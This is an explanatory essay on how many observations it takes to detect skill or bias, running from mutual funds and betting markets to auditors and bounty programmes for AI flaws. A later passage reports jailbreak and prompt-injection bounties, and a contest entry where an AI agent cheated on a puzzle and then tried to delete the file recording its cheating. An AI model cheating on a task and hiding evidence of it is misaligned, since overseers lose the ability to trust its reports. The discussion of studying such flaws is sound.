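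Researchers can learn more by studying many funds together. Cochrane explains in his notes that the variability of returns over time determines how far apart luck alone could push the funds' averages. If luck gives each fund's annual return a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, 20-year averages should have a standard deviation of 5/√20, or 1.1 points. If their actual standard deviation is 1.7, skill (good or bad) must add about 1.3, because variances add. With a sample of a thousand funds, researchers can find that some managers are skilled without being able to tell which ones.

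Fama and French used this idea on returns from January 1984 to September 2006. They ran 10,000 simulations in which funds' returns varied as much as those of real funds but their true alpha (average abnormal return) was zero, then compared the results with the alphas of real funds. After expenses, few funds showed enough skill to cover their costs. Before expenses, the highest and lowest alphas were too far apart to be explained by luck alone. They best fit a spread of true skill across funds with a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, and Fama and French thought their tests were powerful enough to place that figure between 0.75% and 1.75%.

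If that estimate is right, 16% of managers add more than 1.25% a year before expenses, and roughly a fifth have enough skill to cover expenses of 1%. Fama and French found little sign of this fifth when they tested returns after expenses. They allow that such managers may be "hidden by the mass of managers with insufficient skill".

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, estimated that 75% of funds had zero alpha after expenses, 24.4% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha. Their method starts from each fund's p-value, the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as extreme. Funds with zero alpha have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If 37.5% of all funds have p-values above 0.5, and all of these have zero alpha, then another 37.5% must be zero-alpha funds with p-values below 0.5, for a total of 75%.

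The method depends on that second "if". *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou, 2019) simulated funds with more realistic records. Many skilled and unskilled funds also had high p-values, because the test of each fund had little power. The method then classified 65% of funds with a true alpha of plus or minus 2% a year as zero-alpha funds, and 90% of those with an alpha of 1%. Adding more funds did not help, because this bias does not average out across funds. Longer records helped, but even 200 years might not be enough.

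Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou also noticed that the original results were inconsistent. Expenses average about 1% a year, so if 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% must have positive alpha before expenses, but the same method found that only 10% did. This seems to me the most damaging of their points, since it needs no assumptions about what realistic records look like.

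In a reply, *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Scaillet, Barras and Wermers (2019) reproduced the bias but found that reasonable changes to the simulation's settings made it much smaller. They also reported that the method performs far better on data extended to 2018. Harvey and Liu (2022) challenged Fama and French's claim to have enough power. Their paper, *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that the Fama-French method can fail to reject "no skill" even when some funds earn large risk-adjusted returns. An earlier method, which had produced stronger evidence of skill, often reports skill when there is none. After half a century of work on some of the best data in social science, experts still disagree about how many skilled managers their tests would miss.

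Commercial scorecards tend to be less cautious. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues found that only 4.5% of the large-company funds with top-half returns in 2021 stayed in the top half in each of the next four years, compared with 6.25% expected from coin flips. They took this as evidence that success tends to be luck. But of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for two more years, compared with 25% expected from coin flips, which by the same reasoning would be evidence of skill. Both figures probably depend more on which kinds of share were popular than on managers' skill. The share of 2021 winners still in the top half fell from 59% after 2022 to 7% after 2023, and managers' skill is very unlikely to have changed that much in a year.

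### The joint-hypothesis problem

Every test of abnormal returns also relies on a model of normal returns, so more data would not settle the matter. In the 1970s, researchers found that shares with low prices relative to their companies' earnings did better than the standard model of risk predicted. The returns alone could mean either that investors had underpriced these shares or that the shares carried a risk the model left out, for which the higher returns were fair compensation.

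The same ambiguity affects null results, though people notice it less. Fama and French judged funds against a benchmark that included the extra returns on small companies and on "value" shares, which are cheap relative to the company's accounting value. If value shares are underpriced and a manager makes money by buying them, the benchmark includes that gain, so the manager's alpha is zero. Fama and French explicitly take no position on whether these extra returns are rewards for risk or the result of mispricing. Their null result is therefore about skill beyond these known patterns, which may themselves be biases in prices.

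By 1991 researchers had also found that dividend yields and other variables could predict returns over several years. By some estimates, as much as 40% of the variance of two- to ten-year returns was predictable. Fama leaned towards a rational explanation, in which investors demand higher returns at some times than at others. One reason was that the changes in expected returns matched business conditions. But he accepted that existing tests did not establish this explanation and probably never could. A price that falls because investors now demand a higher return, and later recovers, looks just like a price that was irrationally low.

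Fama thought that studies of announcements came closest to escaping the joint-hypothesis problem. The normal return on a share over a day or two is tiny, so the choice of model for calculating it hardly matters. These studies mostly support efficiency, but they have no power to detect Summers's slowly fading error. Summers avoided the joint-hypothesis problem by assuming that the normal return is constant and known. Researchers have to estimate it, so their tests would have even less power than he calculated.

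### Easy profits are scarce

The failure to beat the market shows that large edges are rare. A manager with an edge of 5% a year, whose returns vary by 5 points a year through luck, would have an 80% chance of standing out within about six years. If such managers were common, decades of fund records would show it. Fama and French's estimate implies that only about 2.3% of managers add 2.5% a year or more before expenses.

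A few impressive records don't show that managers can beat the market through skill, because luck alone could produce them. Merton imagines asking 3,000 students to flip a coin until it lands tails. There is a better than even chance that at least one will get 12 or more heads in a row, and a researcher who hears only about that student would conclude that coin-flipping is a skill. Likewise, a manager who has beaten the market 12 years in a row may just have been lucky.

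Results also differ between markets. Morningstar (2026) found that over the ten years to June 2026, only 5% of active funds investing in large US growth companies survived and beat comparable index funds, but more than 44% did so in global real estate and in corporate bonds. Funds' failure to beat the market in the world's most heavily traded shares is therefore weak evidence that they would fail in less heavily traded markets.

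Summers agreed that it is extremely hard to earn abnormal returns from public information. He accepted the usual advice about managing a portfolio, so a saver can buy an index fund without believing that its shares are correctly priced. He objected to treating "no free lunch" as proof that "the price is right". A company that uses its share price to decide whether to build a factory needs that price to be close to fundamental value, and fund managers' failure to beat the market is weak evidence that it is.

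## How many bets does it take to expose a biased betting line?

An auditor can test a bookmaker much faster than they can test a fund manager. A manager produces one noisy return a year, so on the earlier figures it would take about 155 years to detect skill worth 1% a year. A bet on a football game settles within hours. *A statistical theory of optimal decision-making in sports betting* (Dmochowski, 2023) uses data from 5,412 regular-season National Football League (NFL) games from 2002 to 2022. That is about 258 games a season, each a new test of the bookmaker's line, meaning the terms on which it accepts bets.

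*Efficient Spread Betting Markets* (Vandenbruaene, De Ceuster and Annaert, 2022) lists other advantages. The final score reveals what a bet was worth, so researchers need no model of the right price and avoid the joint-hypothesis problem. Results of different games are also nearly independent of each other and aren't correlated with the economy, so a bettor's record is much like a series of coin flips and the sample-size formula for averages applies almost exactly.

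### The break-even win rate

In American football and basketball, people mostly bet against a point spread, a handicap the bookmaker sets to make a game more even. If the spread is 6 points, a bet on the favourite wins only if the favourite wins by more than 6, and a bet on the underdog wins if the underdog loses by less than 6 or wins the game. If the margin is exactly 6, the bookmaker refunds everybody. With a perfect spread, each bet has a 50% chance of winning.

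The bookmaker earns a commission by offering odds of 11 to 10, so a bettor risks $11 to win $10. A bettor who wins a fraction f of bets makes an average profit per bet of

10f − 11(1 − f)

The expected return is zero when f = 11/21, or about 52.4%. A line can therefore be biased without being exploitable. Suppose underdogs beat the spread 51.5% of the time. The spread errs in a predictable direction, but someone who backs every underdog still loses 1.7% of the money staked, compared with 4.5% for someone who bets at random.

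Vandenbruaene and colleagues use two standards. A market is statistically efficient if no strategy's win rate differs from 50%. It is economically efficient if no strategy wins more than 52.4% of the time or less than 47.6%, since a bettor could profit from a strategy that bad by betting the opposite way. Bettors' failure to make money is evidence only of economic efficiency.

Bookmakers may even have a reason to bias the line. The economist Steven Levitt argued in 2004 that they move it against the side the public prefers. Dmochowski (2026), in *The Profit-Bias Identity in Sports Betting*, works out what this earns them. If the split of the money is unrelated to who will win, the bookmaker's expected margin is

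margin = hold + 2(1 + φ) × shading × lean

The hold is the bookmaker's margin on a balanced book, here 4.5%, and φ is the profit on a winning $1 bet, here $0.91. Shading is how far the spread moves a side's chances from 50%, and lean is how far the public's money is from an even split. If 70% of the money is on favourites and the bookmaker sets spreads that favourites beat only 48% of the time, its margin rises to 6.1%. Underdogs then win 52% of bets, still too few for anyone to profit by backing them.

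### From bets to seasons

The result of a single bet, counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, has a standard deviation of about 0.5. If a strategy's true win rate is 55%, its gap from 50% is 0.05, so d is 0.1, as in the sales-forecast example. With the same one-sided 5% test and 80% power, an auditor needs about 620 bets to show that the strategy beats a coin flip. Showing that it makes money takes about 2,240 bets, because 55% is only 2.6 points above break-even.

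| True win rate | Bets to beat 50% | NFL seasons | Bets to beat 52.4% | NFL seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51.5% | 6,900 | 27 | never | never |
| 53.5% | 1,260 | 5 | 12,300 | 48 |
| 55% | 620 | 2.4 | 2,240 | 9 |
| 60% | 150 | 0.6 | 260 | 1 |

These figures assume a bet on every game, but most strategies apply to only some games. If a strategy that wins 55% of its bets applies to one game in four, an auditor needs about 35 seasons to show that it is profitable, and the teams, the rules and the bookmakers will all have changed by then.

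A one-point error in the spread corresponds roughly to the 53.5% row. In a 2023 paper, Dmochowski estimated that when an NFL spread is one point away from the median result, betting on the right side returns about 2.2% of the stake. A bettor could exploit that error, but proving it from wins and losses could take half a century. The same paper grouped games by their spread and found that most spreads were statistically indistinguishable from the median result, but this is weak evidence that the spreads are unbiased. In games with a 6-point spread, the median winning margin was about 4.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 6.3. The interval includes 6, but it also includes margins more than three points below the spread, and a bettor needs an error of only about one point.

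Dmochowski's 2026 paper has a similar limitation. It tested 1,139 Major League Baseball games for shading and detected none, although the public leaned heavily towards favourites. If each game is treated as roughly an even bet, a sample of this size gives 80% power only against shading of 3.7 points or more. The test would miss shading of 2.4 points, enough to reach break-even at 11-to-10 odds, about half the time. Pooling hid a gap in the pymetrics hiring data, but this paper shows that it can also create a misleading pattern. With all games combined, the public's money seemed to follow the losing side, but the pattern disappeared once games were separated by which side was the favourite.

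The same calculation applies to AI forecasters competing against market prices. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the same 5% test and 80% power. It calculates that an agent with a small edge over the market, 0.01 on the benchmark's scoring scale, needs 1,392 predictions to demonstrate that edge. An agent with half that edge needs 5,567.

Small samples can also make an unbiased line look biased. When European soccer moved to empty stadiums during the Covid pandemic, bookmakers' handicaps implied that home advantage had halved. Early results didn't match the handicaps, and some economists concluded that the market was inefficient. As Whelan (2026) recounts in the lecture slides *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, the average home advantage was very close to the bookmakers' figure once enough matches had been played. In *Are Betting Markets Inefficient?*,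 Winkelmann, Ötting and colleagues (2024) used simulations to show that small samples can make a biased market look efficient, and that an efficient market will often look biased for a season. In 14 seasons of real football data, they found inefficiencies in single seasons but none that persisted.

### 628 strategies

Vandenbruaene and colleagues collected 46 papers, covering more than 40 years of research, that tested simple rules for betting against the spread. Some rules backed every home team, while others used tiredness, the weather, jet lag or a team's recent form. The papers contained 628 tests, counting each version of a rule separately. More than half of the rules made a profit on the games used to test them. By the usual tests, 18% had a win rate significantly different from 50%, and 7% were significantly profitable.

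The most persistent error was underrating underdogs. Underdogs beat the spread more than half the time in 20 of 22 tests that covered every underdog, and in 46 of 51 tests restricted to certain sizes of spread. Many of these 73 tests share data, so they are not independent, but the consistency is still unusual. Backing home teams, for example, gave significant results in opposite directions in different samples, which is what chance would produce.

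Underdogs may be underrated because people enjoy backing a likely winner, or because successful teams get more press coverage. Vandenbruaene and colleagues point out that bettors who knowingly pay for the fun of backing favourites aren't making a mistake. The line is biased either way, because an outsider can predict the direction of its error. But the bias is usually too small to profit from. Backing home underdogs in the NFL was significantly profitable between 1973 and 1987, by the ordinary test, but in more recent samples those bets have won less than half the time.

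### The price of correcting for many tests

If researchers test 628 worthless rules at the 5% level, about 31 will look significant by luck. The usual remedy is to raise the threshold for z, the result's distance from the null hypothesis in standard errors, above the ordinary two-sided value of 1.96. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which for 628 tests raises the threshold to 3.95.

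That is too strict when many of the tests are nearly identical. Vandenbruaene and colleagues therefore cut the list to 85 more distinct tests and tried three corrections, all of which gave thresholds of at least 3. They settled on |z| > 3, which is slightly lower than the Bonferroni threshold for even 20 separate tests. At this threshold, only 3% of the 628 tests showed a win rate significantly different from 50%, and none showed a significant profit after the bookmaker's commission.

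One of the findings that did not hold up shows why a correction is needed. Two researchers had reported that home underdogs in playoff games beat the spread over 70% of the time. Others tested playoff strategies on later NFL seasons and a large sample of basketball games, and found no evidence that they worked.

But the stricter threshold also makes real biases harder to find. A strategy that truly wins 55% of the time now needs about 5,400 bets to show a profit with 80% power, instead of 2,240. That is 21 NFL seasons of betting on every game, or almost exactly all of Dmochowski's data. An auditor who stops at 2,240 bets has only 30% power. By the updating rule, a null result would then lower a 50% belief in the strategy to 41%, compared with 17% under the ordinary threshold. With 500 bets, the auditor would miss the strategy about 97% of the time.

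None of the 628 strategies was significantly profitable, which is good evidence against large, obvious edges but much weaker evidence against a strategy that wins 55% of its bets and applies to a few dozen games a year. Vandenbruaene and colleagues accept that their significance threshold makes them miss more real edges. They also observe that the strategies with the largest samples were unprofitable, and that profits appeared mainly in small samples. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the threshold. However, the largest samples come from broad rules, such as backing every underdog, which are the easiest for bookmakers and rival bettors to check.

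An auditor needs fewer bets if they choose one rule in advance and test it only on later games. That is a single test, so the ordinary threshold applies and 2,240 bets are enough. Vandenbruaene and colleagues recommend that researchers retest all the published strategies this way.

### A profit that came from a typing error

One betting strategy that has been retested uses Wikipedia page views. Ramirez, Reade and Singleton measured the "buzz" around women tennis players by how far views of their Wikipedia pages rose above normal the day before a match. They reported that betting on players with more buzz than their opponents earned returns of up to 29% at the odds of Bet365, a large online bookmaker.

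In *Not feeling the buzz*, Clegg and Cartlidge (2023) reproduced these results almost exactly, then found that much of the profit came from a single bet. The data listed Bet365's odds on Polona Hercog to beat Misaki Doi in 2019 as 5.50, so a winning $1 bet would return $5.50. The best odds recorded in the market were 2.10, so the entry was almost certainly an error. The strategy staked more when the odds looked more generous, so it put 39% of its bankroll on Hercog, who won. Without that bet, one version of the strategy lost 6.3% instead of returning the reported 28.8%.

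One version, which bet only on closely matched players, survived. It returned 12.4% on 262 bets, and random betting did as well only 0.2% of the time. That corresponds to a z of about 2.9, just short of the threshold of 3. Clegg and Cartlidge then ran it on matches up to August 2023 and found no further profit after February 2020.

They tentatively suggest that the market may have become more efficient. They also re-estimated how strongly buzz predicts bookmakers' errors. The coefficient was 0.009 originally and 0.001 in the new data, with a standard error of 0.004 both times. Applied to these rounded figures, Perneger and Gayet-Ageron's formula shows that the new data favour no effect over the original effect by about 7 to 1. The data are much weaker evidence on whether the effect disappeared or was never there, because the two estimates differ by only about 1.4 times the standard error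 of their difference.

### Two markets for the same matches

Bets on unlikely winners, or longshots, tend to lose more money than bets on favourites. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias, and it is much easier to detect than a slightly wrong point spread. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches With Betting Odds*, studied 84,230 European matches from 2011 to 2022. They sorted bets from the traditional market, where people bet on a home win, an away win or a draw, into ten equal groups by estimated chance of winning. The longest shots, with an average estimated chance of 14%, lost 17% of the money staked, compared with 2% for the strongest favourites, whose average estimated chance was 63%.

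Detecting a gap this large with 80% power takes roughly 1,500 bets of each kind, and a single season of the 22 leagues in the data provides about 2,300 of each. Yet bettors can't easily profit from the bias, because even bets on favourites lose money. The market fails the test of statistical efficiency but passes that of economic efficiency, at least against anyone who simply backs favourites.

Auditors can understate the bias if they assume the odds are efficient. The standard way to turn odds into probabilities assumes that every bet on a match has the same expected loss. Suppose a favourite has an 80% chance of winning and its backers lose 2% on average, while the longshot has a 20% chance and its backers lose 17%. The standard method gives the longshot a 23% chance and an expected loss of 5.4% on either bet, but someone who bets equally on both sides loses 9.5% on average. In the soccer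 data, the method predicted a loss of 6.5% from betting equally on every outcome, and the actual loss was 7.8%.

Hegarty and Whelan then examined a second market for the same matches. In the Asian handicap market, the bookmaker deducts goals from the stronger team's score, much like a point spread, but usually offers different odds on the two sides. They compared bets with about a 26% chance of winning to bets with about a 48% chance. In the traditional market, bettors lost 9.4% on the longer shots and 6.1% on the shorter ones. In the handicap market, they lost 3.5% and 4.1%, with no sign of the usual favourite-longshot bias. An auditor who correctly found no such bias in the handicap odds would have been wrong to assume that the traditional odds were also free of it.

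The two markets have different customers. Traditional "soft" bookmakers spend heavily on advertising, charge high margins and restrict customers who keep winning. "Sharp" bookmakers, which dominate handicap betting, charge low margins, accept bets from professionals and use those bets to improve their odds. The difference in customers may explain why only one market is biased, but the comparison can't prove it because margins and bet types also differ. Another study found a similar contrast in American sports and attributed it to bettors who like risk and will accept worse odds on longshots. Hegarty and Whelan reply that handicap bets also vary in risk, yet the riskier ones don't have lower returns.

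The bias has lasted. Whelan's slides show it in soccer data up to 2025 and in tennis data from 2010 to 2025, but not in bets with US bookmakers on who will win basketball and baseball games. Whelan suggests that bookmakers compete harder on those two sports because their long seasons keep customers betting night after night.

### Bookmakers that remove successful auditors

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, found a way to make money without predicting soccer results better than bookmakers. They treated the average odds across up to 32 bookmakers, after allowing for commission, as a good estimate of each result's true probability. They bet with a bookmaker when its odds were much better than the average implied.

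On ten years of past matches, the strategy would have made 56,435 bets and returned 3.5%, while random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3%. Kaunitz and colleagues had tuned the strategy on past data, so their next test, a simulation on six months of later matches, is more convincing. In that test, the strategy returned 9.9% on 6,994 bets. A simulation can still assume odds that no bettor could get. When the researchers checked bookmakers' websites, about 30% of the attractive odds had already changed.

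They then made 407 bets on paper and 265 with real money. The real bets returned 8.5%, a profit of $957.50. Within months, bookmakers began to limit their stakes, often to less than the $50 they wanted to bet, so the researchers stopped betting. Together, the 672 paper and real bets returned 6.2%, but random betting would have done as well about one time in 11 (p = 0.089). At these odds, an auditor needs about 2,200 bets for an 80% chance of showing that a 6.2% return isn't luck, far more than the researchers had made when the limits led them to stop.

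These restrictions are common enough that Britain's Gambling Commission investigated them. In early 2025 it requested data on almost 15 million accounts from major online betting firms (SBC News, 2025). The firms had restricted 643,779 of these accounts (4.31%) for commercial reasons in 2024, according to Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures*. Where they limited stakes, they held almost 60% of those accounts to a tenth or less of what the customer wanted to bet. The law firm Wiggin notes that 46.78% of restricted accounts were in lifetime profit, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts.

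These figures imply that firms restricted about 8% of the accounts in profit and 3% of the rest. Most winners therefore kept full access, but many were probably just lucky, and a bookmaker has no reason to remove a customer who will lose the money back. Bookmakers want to remove customers who can predict their errors. Soft bookmakers use software to profile customers, which may be why more than half of restricted accounts were not in profit.

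If a bookmaker removes everyone who can find its errors, the remaining customers will fail to beat it whether or not its odds are biased, so their losses are almost no evidence that the odds are right. The removed bettors also can't correct the odds by betting against them, so a bias can last even after capable people have found it. A sharp bookmaker lets professionals keep betting and adjusts its odds in response, so its odds deserve more trust.

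## How large a flaw survives when searching is costly?

A sharp bookmaker that relies on professional bettors to correct its odds has to leave them something to win. If the odds were perfect, nobody would pay for the data and analysis that keep them accurate. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, made this argument about share prices. If prices reflected everything informed traders know, traders who paid for research would do no better than those who just looked at the price, so everybody would stop paying. Prices would then reflect none of that information, and research would become profitable again. They concluded that the market settles at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", where prices stay wrong by just enough to pay for the research.

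### How much information prices leave out

In their model, anyone who pays a cost c can learn part of a risky asset's return in advance, and the rest is pure chance. Informed traders bid the price up when they expect a high return. Other traders try to infer the information from the price, but they can't do so perfectly because the supply of the asset also varies at random. In equilibrium, the fraction of the information that the price fails to reveal (strictly, of its variance) is

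1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the price and what informed traders know, a is traders' aversion to risk, c is the cost of research, and n is the variance of the knowable part of the return divided by the variance of the rest. If n is 1 and ac is 0.05, the price leaves out about 10.5% of the information. Doubling the cost of research raises this to 22%. At about seven times the original cost, nobody does any research and the price contains none of this information.

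The formula doesn't include random variation in supply. More variation makes the price less informative, but it also makes research more profitable, which attracts more informed traders, and the two effects cancel exactly. The number of people searching is therefore a poor guide to how much they have missed.

Informed traders in this model earn more than the others before research costs are subtracted, but are no better off after. So if professional investors do no better than anyone else after costs, prices might reveal everything the professionals know or might leave out a tenth of it. The exact formula depends on convenient assumptions about risk and probability, and Grossman and Stiglitz could not prove a general version.

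### Mispricings that are hard to trade

In that model, the remaining error only has to be large enough for traders to recover what they spend on research. Much larger errors can survive if trading on them is also costly or risky.

Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, imagine two identical contracts for German government bonds, priced at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the London contract, sells the Frankfurt one and deposits 6,500 marks with the exchanges. The prices must meet by the delivery date, so the trade is sure to make money if held until then. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange immediately demands another 5,000 marks, and a trader who can't raise it must close the trade at a loss.

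Most such traders manage other people's money, which makes the problem worse. Clients who don't understand the trade see only the loss, and may reasonably take it as a sign of incompetence. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, a fully invested fund that turns each dollar into x dollars has its money under management multiplied by

sx + 1 − s

where s measures how strongly clients respond to performance. If s is 3, a 10% loss shrinks the fund by 30%, with two-thirds of the drop coming from withdrawals. The fund loses this money just as the mispricing has widened and the trade has become more attractive. Professionals may therefore do least to correct prices when prices are furthest from fundamental value. An audit team could lose its funding in a similar way, because a funder who sees months without a finding can't easily tell a sound model from a poor team.

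Finding the 3Com mispricing took almost no research. Lamont and Thaler (2003) report in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* that Palm's shares closed their first day of trading at $95.06, while 3Com's closed at $81.81. Each 3Com share carried a claim to about 1.525 Palm shares, so it should have been worth at least $145. These prices implied that the rest of 3Com, a profitable business, was worth minus $63 a share, or minus $22 billion. The *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* discussed the anomaly the next day, yet it lasted for months.

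Lamont and Thaler found 18 cases from 1996 to 2000 in which a company sold a small part of a subsidiary and said it would give the rest to its own shareholders. In six of them, the parent was clearly worth less than its stake in the subsidiary. Options prices implied that shorting the overpriced shares was extremely expensive, so investors who spotted the error could not profit from it.

### When an auditor should give up

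An auditor of an AI model also has to weigh the cost of searching against the reward for success. The toy model below illustrates this trade-off but doesn't come from the economics literature.

Suppose each hour of searching costs the auditor c. If the flaw exists, the auditor has a chance λ of finding it in any given hour (the hit rate), and finding it earns R. If the auditor currently thinks the flaw exists with probability p, another hour has an expected reward of p × λ × R. Searching is therefore worthwhile as long as

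p > c / (λR)

Every hour without a finding lowers p. Once p falls to the threshold, the auditor should stop, because more searching without a finding would only lower it further. A rational auditor who gives up therefore still assigns a probability of about c/(λR) to the flaw existing.

With c = $100, λ = 1/200 and R = $100,000, that probability is 20%. An auditor who started at 50% would reach it after about 280 hours. If the reward were $1 million, the same auditor would search for about 780 hours in total and stop at 2%.

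An auditor who starts at 90% searches for longer but gives up at the same 20%. One who starts at 10% never searches, because the first hour costs $100 and has an expected reward of only $50. If every potential auditor starts at 10%, nobody searches, and the absence of reported flaws is no evidence about the model. A model can therefore keep a good reputation because that reputation discourages people from checking.

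The model also gives a minimum size for flaws worth looking for. Finding a flaw that definitely exists costs c/λ on average, or $20,000 in this example. Suppose a trading firm can make $10,000 for each percentage point of bias in a rival's forecasting model. It won't look for a bias of less than 2 points, even if it is sure there is one. It would look for a 10-point bias, but would stop once it thought the chance of one had fallen to 20%. Larger biases are usually easier to find, which would lower that 20% threshold.

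The analysis optimistically assumes that the auditor knows the hit rate, that the rate stays constant, and that payment is certain. Auditors usually try the easiest places first, so their hit rate falls and they stop when the probability of a remaining flaw is higher. Auditors who dislike risk also stop at a higher probability, as do those unsure of their own skill, because each hour without a find is partly evidence that they are bad at finding this flaw. If the flaw lies in an auditor's blind spot, λ is zero and no reward makes the search worthwhile. An auditor who wrongly assumes a hit rate of 1/200 in this case will work for 280 hours and report a 20% chance of a flaw, when the right figure is still 50%. Researchers can measure hit rates by planting flaws in models, as a later section describes.

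### Several auditors

Suppose five equally good auditors compete for the same $100,000, search independently and all know that nobody has succeeded yet. An extra hour gives each of them the same chance of winning as before, so they also stop at 20%. Competition among similar auditors therefore doesn't make the search more thorough, but it does make it faster, since each auditor stops after about 55 hours instead of 280.

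A better or cheaper competitor makes the search more thorough. An auditor with a hit rate of 1/50 would continue until the probability of a flaw fell to 5%, and so would one with a hit rate of 1/200 whose time cost $25 an hour. This is one reason to expect cheap AI auditors to change the calculation. The remaining probability depends on the auditor with the lowest ratio of cost to hit rate (c/λ), provided that this auditor takes part.

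Competition can also discourage searching. Bounty programmes generally don't pay for a vulnerability someone else has already reported, according to an Algorithmic Justice League guide reproduced in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025). If an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that any flaw they find will be a duplicate, the expected reward halves and the threshold doubles to 40%. Potential auditors may also never start because they assume others have already searched.

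### Who pays for finding a flaw

A trader profits directly from a mispricing, so nobody has to fund a reward, and a bigger error usually pays more. Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model usually earns only what somebody else has chosen to offer. That offer often comes from the developer, who may face bad publicity, legal claims and retraining costs if the search succeeds.

A developer can pay an auditor a fixed fee or offer a bounty, which pays only for findings. With a fixed fee, the auditor gains nothing directly from an extra hour of work and may hope that a clean report will bring repeat business. But a contract can specify the hours and methods, which gives outsiders some basis for estimating how likely the search was to find a flaw, whereas with a bounty they may not know whether anyone searched.

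Bounties for bias have been small. Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024 and found five programmes, all run by US organisations and launched between 2021 and 2024. Prize pools ranged from $7,000 to $24,000. Twitter ran the first in 2021 and has not held another. It gave participants one week to find harms in an algorithm that cropped images. Users had already complained of racial bias, and Twitter had published its own analysis and partly withdrawn the tool. According to the organisers, entrants found a variety of biases beyond race and gender. Entrants earned more points for harms that affected more people, which discouraged them from looking for biases against small groups.

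The prize pools Kucenko and colleagues list total less than $80,000. By comparison, Microsoft paid 562 researchers a record $20 million for finding security bugs, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million*. Many AI bounties still exclude bias and fairness, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems.

Safety bounties fall somewhere in between. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a public programme that mainly covers agents taking harmful actions, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. The programme does not list bias, although OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case. The maximum reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. An attack in which somebody else's text hijacks a user's agent must work at least half the time to qualify. One that works once in a hundred attempts would not, so a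 lack of rewarded reports is weak evidence that rare failures of this kind are absent.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted only six rewarded vulnerabilities in OpenAI's programme since July 2025. The average recent payment was $250, the programme's minimum. The post's three possible explanations are that OpenAI's systems are mostly robust, that few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets the rules narrowly to save money. It finds the first most likely, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or rejected. The small rewards suggest a fourth explanation, that skilled people had better-paid work elsewhere.

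Developers pay more for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised the top reward in its biology programme to $50,000. The forum post puts Anthropic's maximum for a similar challenge at $35,000, and Google's maximum for AI vulnerabilities, which exclude jailbreaks, at $20,000. The security company Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading models, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. OpenAI offers the largest single reward among these programmes, up to $172,000 with bonuses, for conventional security flaws, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout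 to $172,000 with bonuses*.

The next table applies the toy model to some of these rewards. The second column gives the longest average search that the reward would cover if the flaw were certain to exist and each hour of searching cost $100. The third gives the probability at which an auditor with a hit rate of 1/200 would give up.

| Reward | Hours covered | Probability of a flaw when the auditor stops |
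|---|---|---|
| $3,500, Twitter's first prize | 35 | Never starts |
| $7,500, OpenAI's safety maximum | 75 | Never starts |
| $50,000, OpenAI's biology maximum | 500 | 40% |
| $172,000, OpenAI's security maximum | 1,720 | 12% |

Actual hit rates vary widely, and some flaws take an afternoon to find. But someone working only for money won't start a 200-hour search for $7,500.

People also search for flaws for reasons other than money. In August and September 2025, Palisade Research offered prizes for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest received 295 submissions and awarded nine prizes of $250 to $1,000. The prizes totalled $3,750, or about $13 per submission, so many entrants must have had other reasons to take part. In the winning entry, an agent told to solve a puzzle by hand wrote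 a program to solve it, then tried to delete the file that recorded its cheating. Turtayev and colleagues caution that entrants could keep adjusting their scenarios until the agent misbehaved, which differs from finding misbehaviour in ordinary use. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is.

### Whether higher rewards find more flaws

If some flaws go unreported because looking for them doesn't pay, a higher reward should lead people to find and report them. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward for security bugs in its main bounty programme from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang, Banchio and colleagues compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). Reports that Google's reviewers marked as having exceptional merit rose from 1.5 to 4.67 a month. Google programmes whose rewards hadn't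 changed had no significant increase in reports of any type of bug.

The total number of bugs also rose by about 37%, but Wang and colleagues did not find definitive evidence that the higher rewards caused the increase. The evidence is stronger for bugs in Google's most sensitive systems, where rewards rose most, although other events around the same time could have contributed.

The number of newcomers didn't rise noticeably, but a small group of them were unusually productive, and researchers already in the programme found more of the valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the existing researchers may always have been able to find such bugs, but that the old rewards didn't justify the effort. In that case, serious reports were scarce before July 2024 partly because of Google's low rewards, and their scarcity would have been poor evidence that its systems were secure. The researchers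 would have behaved like the costly auditor in the first section, who resumes searching when the reward rises. The same experiment on bias would be valuable, but nobody has come close to running it because the prize pools have been too small.

### Reasons to keep quiet

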